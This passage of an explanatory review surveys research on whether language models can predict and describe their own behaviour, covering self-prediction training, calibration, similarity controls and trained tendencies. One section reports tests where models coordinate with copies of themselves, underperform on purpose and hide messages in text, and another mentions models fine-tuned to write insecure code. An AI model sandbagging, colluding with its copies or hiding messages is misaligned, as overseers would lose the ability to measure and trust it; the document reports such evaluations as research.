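This favours self-simulation over a stored self-model learned from the examples, since a model trained on GPT-3.5's answers had no examples of its own behaviour to learn from. It also weakens the cross-prediction result as evidence of privileged access. GPT-4o seems to have kept falling back on its own answers, while the test depends on it making good use of its evidence about Llama. The gap between the two forecasters may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to fine-tune one model to imitate another well. A different kind of outside predictor might learn more from the same 30,000 examples.

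A model almost identical to Llama would be a more revealing outside predictor. If it could predict Llama as well as Llama does, Llama's advantage would come from resemblance rather than from being the same model. In a similar comparison on the chart, the self-trained Llama predicted the answers of the original Llama, before this training, 49% of the time, exactly as often as it predicted its own. This is weak evidence, because the self-trained Llama was trained on the original's answers.

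*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* compares the 2024 result with later work that controlled statistically for similarity and found no further advantage for a model predicting itself. The paper concludes that models do model themselves better than they model others, because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but that none of this demonstrates explicit awareness of their own processing. This is a reasonable reading of the cross-prediction experiment. A model can use its own weights, which the outside model lacks, but it may use them only to answer the quoted prompt.

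### Probabilities that were not in the training data

The training examples gave only the property of the model's most likely answer, not how likely that answer was. Binder and colleagues therefore asked whether trained models' predictions could match the probabilities of their own behaviour.

In the earlier example of the model that names an animal, a calibrated forecaster answers "a" (for "cat" or "bat") 70% of the time and "e" (for "bear") 30% of the time. A forecaster that had learned only the most likely answer might always answer "a". It would be right 70% of the time, but its probabilities would be off by 30 percentage points for both letters.

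To measure such errors, the researchers took 1,000 held-out prompts and sampled both the ordinary answer and the prediction 20 times at temperature 1. They added up the probabilities of answers that share a property, such as "cat" and "bat". Then they sorted these probabilities into bins, compared the average behaviour with the average prediction in each bin, and averaged the absolute differences. A score of 0 would mean perfect calibration.

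The error in predicting the second character of Llama 70B's animals was 23.0 points before training. Training Llama on itself reduced the error to 8.7 points, while GPT-4o trained on Llama had an error of 21.3 points. Results for the other properties were more mixed.

| Model predicted | Property | Model before training | Other model trained on it | Model trained on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
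| GPT-4o | First word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | Second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | Ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | Among named options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 70B | First word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B | Second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B | Ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 70B | Among named options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

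On all four properties, GPT-4o predicted its own probabilities better than Llama predicted them. Llama predicted its own probabilities clearly better than GPT-4o did on the first two properties and slightly better on named options, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's probabilities with lower error on ethical stance.

The researchers also measured errors separately for the most likely, second most likely and third most likely behaviour. For Llama's second characters, the errors were 12.3, 3.5 and 3.4 points, and for GPT-4o's they were 22.1, 4.5 and 3.8. They interpret the low errors for the second and third as a sign that the models account for alternatives they were never trained on. These errors may also be low because less likely behaviours have small probabilities, which leaves less room for error.

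The good calibration scores are hard to explain if the model merely memorised its most common answers, but easy to explain if it works out a distribution over answers and then converts each answer into its property. In that case, a model that names "cat" 60% of the time when asked directly would also base about 60% of its predictions on "cat". A commenter in the forum discussion similarly argued that if training just adds one calculation to the end of the original question, the two distributions should match over repeated samples. Calibration is good evidence for self-simulation, but it doesn't answer the objection about resemblance, because we would expect the same result if that objection were correct.

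### Predicting changed behaviour

If a model predicts itself using a fixed record of how it used to answer, its predictions should become less accurate when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself. They changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among the examples.

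The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts it had not seen. Suppose it would previously have continued a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China". When asked to predict the second character of its continuation, it would answer "h" if its prediction followed the new behaviour and "o" if it followed the old. On held-out prompts where the answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

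| Property | GPT-4o old | GPT-4o new | GPT-4 old | GPT-4 new | Llama 70B old | Llama 70B new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% | 7.2% | 47.2% | 12.6% | 47.7% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% | 19.6% | 45.5% | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% | 15.6% | 30.9% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| Among named options | 33.6% | 66.4% | 22.0% | 78.0% | 69.6% | 30.4% |
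| Average | 21.7% | 35.4% | 12.2% | 33.6% | 19.5% | 30.4% |

For ethical stance and named options, each model's two percentages add up to 100. These questions have only two answers, and the test includes only cases where the answer changed, so a prediction that doesn't match the new behaviour must match the old. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored far higher than that on both properties. Llama scored below 50% on named options, where its predictions mostly matched its old answers. The researchers describe the results for Llama and GPT-3.5 as weaker.

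The fine-tuning may have made GPT-4o's answers more uniform and so easier to predict. To correct for this, the researchers resampled the test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer would be equally accurate for the old and new behaviour. Prediction accuracy barely changed, at 36.3% for the new behaviour and 21.3% for the old, so more uniform answers do not explain the difference, at least for GPT-4o.

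Self-prediction training had already caused a smaller change of the same kind. GPT-4o learned to predict itself from answers it gave before this training, but in the chart of all the models, its predictions match its new answers more often (50%) than its old ones (40%). For GPT-4, the figures are 52% and 39%. These figures are not corrected for changes in how predictable the answers are, so they are weaker evidence than the main test.

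These results make it unlikely that GPT-4o and GPT-4 rely on a fixed self-model stored during self-prediction training. If they did, they should have kept predicting their old answers. They could still have a self-model that updates whenever their behaviour changes, but how that update happens would need explaining. Self-simulation requires no separate update, because the same weights produce both the answer and the prediction.

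The test is less informative about whether other models could predict GPT-4o's new behaviour. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way, and so could not predict it, but they did not run this comparison. A skeptic who thinks the model treats the hypothetical question as a rephrasing of the original question would also expect its predictions to change with its answers.

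When the researchers trained models on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers, the models also began to lose the ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this loss, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple. Further training on other material can apparently weaken the ability that self-prediction training adds.

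### Where training did not help

Even with training, most models failed to beat the baseline on features of longer answers, though some of the failures on length, sentiment and a character's name are more informative than others. One length question is about a short paragraph on photosynthesis, with the choices "1 to 10", "11 to 20" and "more than 20" words. Nearly every such paragraph has more than 20 words, so always guessing that option would be almost unbeatable on this prompt. The sentiment question, which is about a film review, is a better test. The model is given the title and director of a 2022 drama from Peru and must express either strong approval or strong disapproval. Nothing in the prompt favours either, so a model with any consistent tendency to praise or criticise such films could have used that tendency to predict its answer.

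Binder and colleagues left these properties out of their main evaluation, reasoning that if no model can predict a property, there is no advantage to measure. This is sensible for comparing forecasters, but it means the headline accuracies cover mostly easier properties.

Training GPT-4o to predict itself did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. The researchers compared the trained model with the original and with a control. They had trained the control on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, so that it became familiar with the format without having to predict itself.

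The three models had almost identical overall scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances: 0.47 for the original, 0.49 for the control and 0.48 for the self-trained model. The self-trained model improved on only one task, Predict Tokens, where it scored 0.41 and the other two scored 0.26. That task closely resembles the training, so the gain shows little transfer.

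The researchers also ran tests from OpenAI in which a model coordinates with copies of itself, underperforms on purpose, or hides messages in text. Self-prediction might especially help a model coordinate and hide messages. The self-trained GPT-4o's coordination score rose from slightly below zero to zero, which is still poor. It did worse than the control at underperforming on purpose. Its score on hiding messages rose by one percentage point, which the researchers attributed to ordinary variation between training runs.

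If self-prediction training had given GPT-4o a general self-model, some of these scores should have improved. The narrow gains are consistent with the model having learned to work out a short answer and extract a feature from it.

### Training experiments on open models in 2026

Later researchers have trained smaller open models to predict themselves, but with different questions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses nine tasks. Some, such as predicting the full output or estimating how often a feature will appear in it, resemble the 2024 questions. In several others, the model predicts how an edit to the prompt would affect its answer. Models may write out their reasoning before they reply, which Binder and colleagues did not allow.

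Zeng and colleagues correct for easy questions by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, which works much like the most-common-answer baseline. A resulting skill score of 0 means no better than the dummy.

The models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. A correct forecast earned up to 1 point, and a readable format earned another 0.5. The training questions came from roughly 100 public datasets, excluding the four used for evaluation. Overall skill rose in three families of open models, and some of the improvement transferred to tasks not used in training.

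The gains did not reliably depend on a model predicting itself, as models had no consistent advantage in forecasting their own behaviour when the researchers compared forecasts across Llama and Qwen models. The researchers conclude that the training improves knowledge of how models behave, and that this need not involve privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* similarly found a tie between two small models, and training there also improved forecasts on held-out questions from two sources.

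These results do not directly contradict the 2024 findings. The models were much smaller than Llama 70B, and the GPT-3.5 results had already shown that a weaker model may have almost no advantage in predicting itself. Many of the questions also concerned changes to a prompt, and to answer those by simulating itself, a model has to work out two answers. Repeating the second-character test on a current open model would be the simplest way to check whether the original result still holds, but none of these experiments does so.

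*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did find an advantage for a model's own explanations, in every model family. Some models might have had this advantage because they could draw on their private reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, had it too. So some self-advantage can appear without self-prediction training. The advantage may still be only resemblance, since a model from another family may also differ in how it interprets the question it is explaining.

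Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions could describe how they behaved before training. The same problem had led Binder and colleagues to train in two stages. Measuring the new behaviour and training on it may change the behaviour again. A model would predict itself accurately only if training on the latest records no longer made those records out of date.

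Zeng and colleagues faced the same issue because they usually took the correct answers from the model before training. They judged this acceptable because training changed the weights only slightly. Judging by the 2024 figures, the problem may be partly self-correcting for short answers, because GPT-4o's forecasts moved with its behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, forecasts did not adapt as generally. Training on single prompts improved forecasts about single prompts but not about the model's broader tendencies. Training on behaviour rates improved estimates of those rates but did not help the models use the specific test questions when shown them.

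## Asking untrained models about their own outputs

Binder and colleagues could learn little from models they had not trained in self-prediction, because these models often refused to answer or used the wrong format. Other researchers have designed tests that models can follow without this training. These tests measure whether models can already predict properties of their own outputs.

### Benchmarks

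The self-prediction test on which several models did fairly well in 2024 is part of Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). In another SAD task, a model must predict which of two equally applicable decision rules it would use in a given scenario. Every model did only marginally better than chance on this task, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. General knowledge is less helpful for this task because neither rule is more correct.

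Newer models do much better on SAD overall. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* page lists 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SAD-mini, a shorter version of the test. But SAD-mini has only five of the full test's 16 tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *SAD* page, and a single score for all five doesn't show how much self-prediction has improved.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) includes a test of whether a model can predict its own word associations. The model lists five words it associates with a target word. In a separate session, it sees candidate words and predicts which of them were on its list. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 63% accuracy. Ezra and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but most candidates were not on the lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50% and might have beaten o4-mini. The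 models instead tended to predict too many words.

The same researchers also asked models whether they would answer each of about 1,000 questions, some of them about crime or other dangerous subjects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models made most of their errors by predicting a refusal and then answering.

An example from Zeng and colleagues suggests how such errors can arise. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to use at least one function from a list of built-ins when writing a short program about nested parentheses. It estimated 92%, reasoning that max() was the usual choice, but only one of its five programs used a function on the list. The model seems to have relied on what programmers usually do, which any observer could know, but its own habits were different. The researchers picked this example because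 the model failed, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

Naphade and colleagues compared models' predictions of their own outputs with other models' predictions of them, which the tests described above did not do. The models had no self-prediction training. The tasks included predicting a particular word of an answer, predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma, and recognising which of several similar prompts had produced a given text. In another task, a model wrote ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model had to guess it. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them on average (p = 0.021). Even Qwen3-235B, which was the worst at predicting itself, did so better than the other models predicted it.

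This is the best evidence that an advantage can appear without training, but it has weaknesses. The clue task leaves little room for an advantage, because nearly every model scored above 90%. The word task is hard to interpret because the paper gives the range of positions as 1 to 10 in one place and 1 to 3 in another, and first words are much easier to predict than later ones. Most importantly, the outside forecasters were different models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A model could predict its own outputs better than they do simply because it resembles itself more than they resemble it.

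### Two measures of a model's preference

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed the experiments in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* to deal with this problem. They chose questions about language because the probabilities a model assigns to text can be measured directly and compared with the model's answers.

Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The direct measure of a model's preference is the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences:

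ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Suppose the log probabilities are −32 for the sentence with "are" and −35 for the one with "is". The difference is 3, so the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the first sentence as the second (e³ ≈ 20).

For the prompted measure, ΔMeta, the researchers showed the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked, for example, which was the better English sentence. They compared the probabilities it gave to the replies "1" and "2". Models can favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results.

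Suppose the model gives the correct sentence a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The log ratios are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so their average, ΔMeta, is 0.90. Both measures show a preference for "are", but the prompted preference is much weaker. The main analysis tests whether the two measures rise and fall together across many pairs, so this difference in scale doesn't affect it.

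The researchers used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. They needed open models because most commercial ones don't provide the necessary probabilities. They started with 1,048 sentence pairs, but nearly all the models gave the same answer on many of them, which made self-knowledge hard to detect. The main analysis therefore used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

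Models usually chose the grammatical sentence under both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If each measure picks the grammatical sentence 90% of the time, for example, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance. A kappa of 0.25 would then mean that they agree on 86.5%, a quarter of the way from 82% to 100%.

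So a model's answers about sentences poorly predict the probabilities it assigns to them. The answers could still predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of other models.

### Controlling for similarity

To test this, Song and colleagues correlated each model's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. Because every model is most similar to itself, they also measured the similarity of each pair of models by correlating their direct preferences. They then used a regression to test whether the correlation was stronger when both sets of preferences came from the same model than similarity alone would predict.

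Suppose a model's prompted answers correlate at 0.10 with the probabilities of a model whose similarity to it is 0.5, and at 0.18 with those of a model whose similarity is 0.9. A straight line through these points reaches 0.20 at a similarity of 1, which is the model's similarity to itself. If its answers correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, being the same model adds nothing. If they correlate at 0.30, the same-model effect is 0.10, which the researchers would count as evidence of introspection.

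They found no such effect. Prompted answers did carry information about probabilities, and more so for similar models. But after the regression adjusted for similarity, a model's prompted answers correlated about 0.05 more strongly with the probabilities of other models, whether from the same family or not, than with its own, the opposite of a self-advantage. Without this adjustment, the correlation with its own probabilities was only 0.03 higher than with those of unrelated models.

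The OLMo models allowed a closer comparison because they included near twins at two sizes, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on the same data in a different order and with different random seeds. If a model's answers reflect information that only it has, they should match its own probabilities better than its twin's.

They repeated the comparison with a simpler task, in which a model chose between two possible next words. They used four sets of 1,000 items. Two sets came from Wikipedia and recent news, and in these one word was clearly right. For example, the choices after "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their" were "base" and "untrained". The other two sets used nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, so that models could not agree just by picking the right answer.

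The table gives the average correlation between an OLMo model's prompted answers and the other OLMo models' probabilities, and then how much the correlation changes when the model's own probabilities are used instead. The other models include near twins and models of the other size.

| Test items | Correlation with other OLMo models | Change for the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs with disagreement | 0.145 | −0.011 |
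| All sentence pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. The word tasks also showed no same-model effect across all 21 models, nor did a separate analysis of models with at least 70 billion parameters. That analysis included no near twins, though, so the closest comparison covers only fairly small models.

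### What the null result shows

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they trained models to predict themselves and did not control for how similar the models were. In defense of the 2024 result, self-prediction may need training to bring it out, in which case a failure without training is unsurprising. But the untrained models clearly understood the language questions, since they usually chose the grammatical sentence.

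Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might succeed where these open ones failed. This can't fully explain the conflict, because one of their models was Llama 3.1 70B, which had a large advantage in the 2024 experiments. The difference must come at least partly from the training, the task or how the researchers measured success.

Binder and colleagues asked about a property of an answer the model would give, whereas most of the language questions were about English. A model that can recognize an ungrammatical sentence should label it ungrammatical, even if it would be fairly likely to write it. Only three of the eight prompts in the sentence experiment asked which sentence the model would produce. The main results average over all the prompts, so a self-advantage on those three could have been diluted.

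A model may also be unable to report the probability of a whole sentence, whatever the prompt. Software calculates this probability by combining the probabilities of every token in the sentence. To reply "1" or "2", a model would have to do something similar inside the network for two sentences, and the surrounding question may itself change the probabilities. Ordinary training doesn't obviously teach this. The word experiment partly addresses this objection, because it needs only the probabilities of two possible next words and still found no self-advantage.

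A different experiment supports the idea that models can't access some of their internal quantities. Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. Llama 3.1 8B did well when the labels were related to the meaning of the sentences. When they removed this relationship, its accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common answer, although its activations still determined the labels. The model had probably been using the meaning of the sentences.

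The similarity control has a more basic limitation. Suppose a model's prompted answers are a noisy measure of its own probabilities and correlate with them at 0.20. If the noise is unrelated to other models, the answers' correlation with another model's probabilities will be 0.20 multiplied by the similarity between the two models. That gives 0.10 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.18 for a similarity of 0.9, as in the example above. The regression would find no same-model effect, even though the answers were based on the model's own probabilities.

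Near twins don't solve this problem. If the similarity between twins is 0.95, the expected correlations are 0.20 for the model itself and 0.19 for its twin, and a difference that small is easy to miss. In the sentence experiment, the similarity between twins' direct preferences was statistically indistinguishable from a model's similarity to itself.

So the absence of a same-model effect doesn't rule out that models use their own probabilities, but other parts of the results count against it. If a model read its own probabilities noisily, its correlation with itself would fall on the line, but the correlations with less similar models were higher than the line predicts, as one would expect if the prompted answers drew largely on knowledge of English that all the models share. Either way, asking a model these questions reveals no more about its own probabilities than about those of a nearly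 identical model.

### Guessing the temperature

Another test asks a model about its temperature, a setting that affects its output. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". Both answers were right, but the researchers note that the model's judgments were not always correct. They used the examples to illustrate their definition of introspection, not to measure accuracy.

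Song and colleagues, in the paper that defines introspection partly by how much computation it takes, repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or one with no style specified, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They tried each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

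The requested style largely determined the answer. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four models also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models were judging how creative the sentence looked, which depended heavily on the prompt.

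In a second experiment, the researchers kept only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared a model's judgment of a sentence it had just written with the judgments of other models, which received the sentence and a description of the request. The model that wrote the sentence did no better than the others, and none did better than random guessing. The same model also did no better when shown the sentence in a new conversation.

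These results undermine the elephant example as evidence of reliable self-knowledge, but they are less informative about self-prediction in general. The network never receives the temperature setting and can only infer it from the text. The model also judges the sentence after it is written, so it is not forecasting anything.

In principle, a model could still have an advantage over another model in judging its own output. At a high temperature, the software more often picks words to which the model gave a low probability. The model could detect this by comparing the sentence with the probabilities it had assigned, while another model would have to rely on its own, different probabilities. The temperature experiment found no sign that models make this comparison.

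But an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that some models can make a similar comparison. The researcher inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. It accepted the word as intentional more often when the researcher had added the word's activation pattern to Claude's processing of the text before it. Adding the pattern after the word did not have the same effect.

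Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, which an observer reading only the text could not see. This is better evidence of access to internal information than the temperature studies provide, although it concerns a word already in the text and required artificially changing the model.

### Self-modelling without awareness

The same paper's interpretation is that models are better at modeling themselves because they have privileged access to their own "learned abstractions", the ways of representing and grouping things that they acquired in training. To answer a hypothetical question about its output, a model can use the same abstractions it would use to produce that output, without detecting that it is doing so. This interpretation is consistent with both the 2024 advantage and the missing same-model effect.

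On this interpretation, a near twin should predict the model's outputs almost as well as the model does, because training on the same data has probably given it very similar abstractions. A model from another family should do worse, even after seeing many examples of the first model's behaviour. The model's access is therefore privileged only relative to observers that lack its abstractions. This interpretation fits self-simulation well, since a model also uses its own abstractions when it works out an answer internally.

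This is still an interpretation, because the language study did not train its models to predict each other and the 2024 study had no independently trained near twins. A direct test would train two OLMo twins to predict themselves and each other, then score them only on prompts they answer differently. On those prompts, a model that used only the abstractions it shares with its twin would have no advantage in predicting itself.

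## Describing tendencies put in by training

Researchers can look more directly for a stored self-model by training a new tendency into a model and then asking the model about it. They choose the tendency, so they know what a correct description would be. The training examples show the behaviour but never name it. The researchers ask about it in a fresh conversation, so the model can't work out the answer from its earlier choices.

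### Risky choices and insecure code

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to be consistently risk-seeking or risk-averse. A risk-seeking model might learn to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. No example labeled the risky option, but the models could report whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse. The researchers also trained models to write code with security holes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example of what such a model can say about itself.

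Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these tests on open models, along with a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. They trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The last column gives the share of replies they classified as self-aware.

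| Trained behaviour | Model | One of the questions | Self-aware replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma 2 9B | Does it prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Is its code secure or insecure? | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | Which of ten words does it want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | The same kind of question | 68% |

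An outsider could do just as well on the first two questions, because anyone who reads a few hundred choices between gambles will notice that the chosen option is always the riskier one. These reports therefore don't meet Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, under which the outsider has access to the training data. Bozoukov and colleagues did not test an outsider.

The model probably doesn't answer by simulating itself. A question such as "risk or safety?" contains no gamble, so the model would have to invent one, choose, and then classify its choice. A stored summary ("I take risks") would be a simpler explanation, but not the simplest.

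### Does the description come with the behaviour?

Before fine-tuning, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text by and about people who take risks, who often call themselves risk-takers. Fine-tuning the model on risky choices might strengthen everything it associates with risk, including the word "risk-taker". The model would then describe itself correctly without having learned anything about itself.

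Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for this in Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter on one layer and looked at what it added to the network's activations. Apart from its sign and strength, the added pattern was almost the same whether the text was a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to avoid risk, the ten tokens that this pattern most favoured included "cautious", "cautions" and "lowering", but also "clarinet". Adding a single fixed pattern, with no adapter, was enough to make the model show the trained tendency in both its choices and its descriptions of itself. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results for insecure code, where one fixed pattern made 76% to 87% of replies self-aware, depending on how they derived it.

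The effect is at least specific to the behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the risk pattern and asked about code, only 18% to 22% of replies counted as self-aware, and the reverse test gave 10% to 11%. So the training doesn't just make models report bad habits in general. But we would expect the same results if each pattern strengthened a different concept the model already had.

A related worry is that a trained tendency may not be what causes the model to report it. In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out that fine-tuning might put in a preference for risk and, separately, the knowledge "I am risk-seeking". If the preference vanished, the model would still report it. Betley and colleagues had raised the same possibility, that the behaviour and the report are "two different effects of the same training data".

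Morris and Plunkett don't count a report of this kind as introspection, because it doesn't depend on the state it describes. It would still be a stored self-model, and it could support good forecasts as long as the behaviour stayed the same.

### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, dealt with the pretraining objection by making the tendencies random. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute i, the researchers drew a random weight ω_i between −100 and +100. The character chose the option o with the higher score:

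score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Each o_i is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled to a common range. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 for floor area and +50 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only on these. The first has values of 0.9 and 0.4, which gives −72 + 20 = −52. The second has values of 0.3 and 0.2, which gives −24 + 10 = −14. Macbeth takes the second condo, which is smaller and has lower ceilings. A reader could not predict this choice from common sense, and no text from before the experiment could contain it.

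The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating how heavily the character weighed each attribute of the options. They then had each model make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. In separate conversations, they showed the model two options and asked it to imagine being the character and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, but not which option it would choose. They averaged ten reports per character.

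| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' weights and weights behind the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Model's reports and weights behind its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports and the same weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model's reports after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row shows the control for common sense. The original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, could barely guess the weights, so the trained models' reports must reflect something they learned from the examples.

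For the last row, the researchers trained each model to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The improvement carried over to 100 new characters that had not been part of the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, where the models had to infer what the character would like. For these characters, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

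This carry-over matters if the aim is to get models to explain their ordinary behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result with random weights. The models presumably used common sense to choose the cereal, so common sense is again useful for guessing the weights. Another model might have guessed the same weights, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether one would.

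The researchers also didn't test an outsider with the training data, who would have been hard to beat. Someone who worked out the researchers' weights exactly would score 0.84 on GPT-4o, well above the model's own 0.54. A regression on the fifty training choices for each character should recover the five weights closely, though not exactly. The researchers measured the model's weights the same way, with fifty choices per character. Using random weights therefore answers the objection about pretraining, but it doesn't show that the model knows anything an outsider couldn't learn from the same examples.

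Self-simulation is an unlikely explanation for these reports. If the model worked out internally which condo it would choose, it would learn only that one beats the other, and even ten such choices would reveal little about five separate weights. The model more likely draws on something stored about the character's preferences.

But the prompts ask the model to imagine being Macbeth, so it may have learned that Macbeth likes small condos rather than anything about itself. Models can state other facts that their training data only implies. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained Gemma on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and in some versions of the experiment it could then sometimes name the city. Plunkett and colleagues' models may be describing Macbeth's preferences in the same way.

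Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect, since training on the choices might also have given them a separate tendency to report the weights correctly. Singh and colleagues say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring the decision as it happens.

### When the reports become accurate

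Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside open models to see whether the choices and the reports have a common source. They repeated the random-preference experiment with the Qwen3 family. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose long before it learned to report, and it was not trained on any reports. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the researchers' weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports.

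The smaller models also learned to choose well, but none of them learned to report accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, so they tended to report the reverse of their preferences. The researchers can't fully explain this.

Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the 14-billion-parameter model's reports much more accurate. Training only later layers didn't help. The researchers suggest that the preferences have to be stored early enough in the network for later layers to put them into words. Consistent with this, the 32-billion-parameter model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier once its reports had become accurate.

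If the reports and choices were separate effects of the training, they could depend on different weights. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues took the 32-billion-parameter model at an early stage, when its reports were poor, and at a late stage, when they were good. They trained 32 small adapters on top of each version, one per new character, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between the two sets of estimates was 0.34 for the late-stage adapters and 0.08 for the early-stage ones.

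They also ranked an adapter's parts by importance for one task, switched on only the most important, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect.

This is the best evidence so far that reports can depend on the preferences they describe. But every accurate adapter was on the late version of the model and every inaccurate one was on the early version, so the two groups differed in more than accuracy. Within the early version, the link between a character's similarity score and the accuracy of the report was weak (r = 0.20). The delay also may not be general, since Gemma 4 31B reported accurately in some training runs and not in others, but its reports never lagged behind its choices in this way.

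The researchers also tested the Qwen model with written reasoning switched on. Its reports then stayed fairly accurate throughout training, even when its immediate answers were poor. Perhaps writing lets the model work through imagined choices that it can't work through in a single pass. But the researchers tried this on only one training run and don't say what the model wrote.

### Arbitrary opening words

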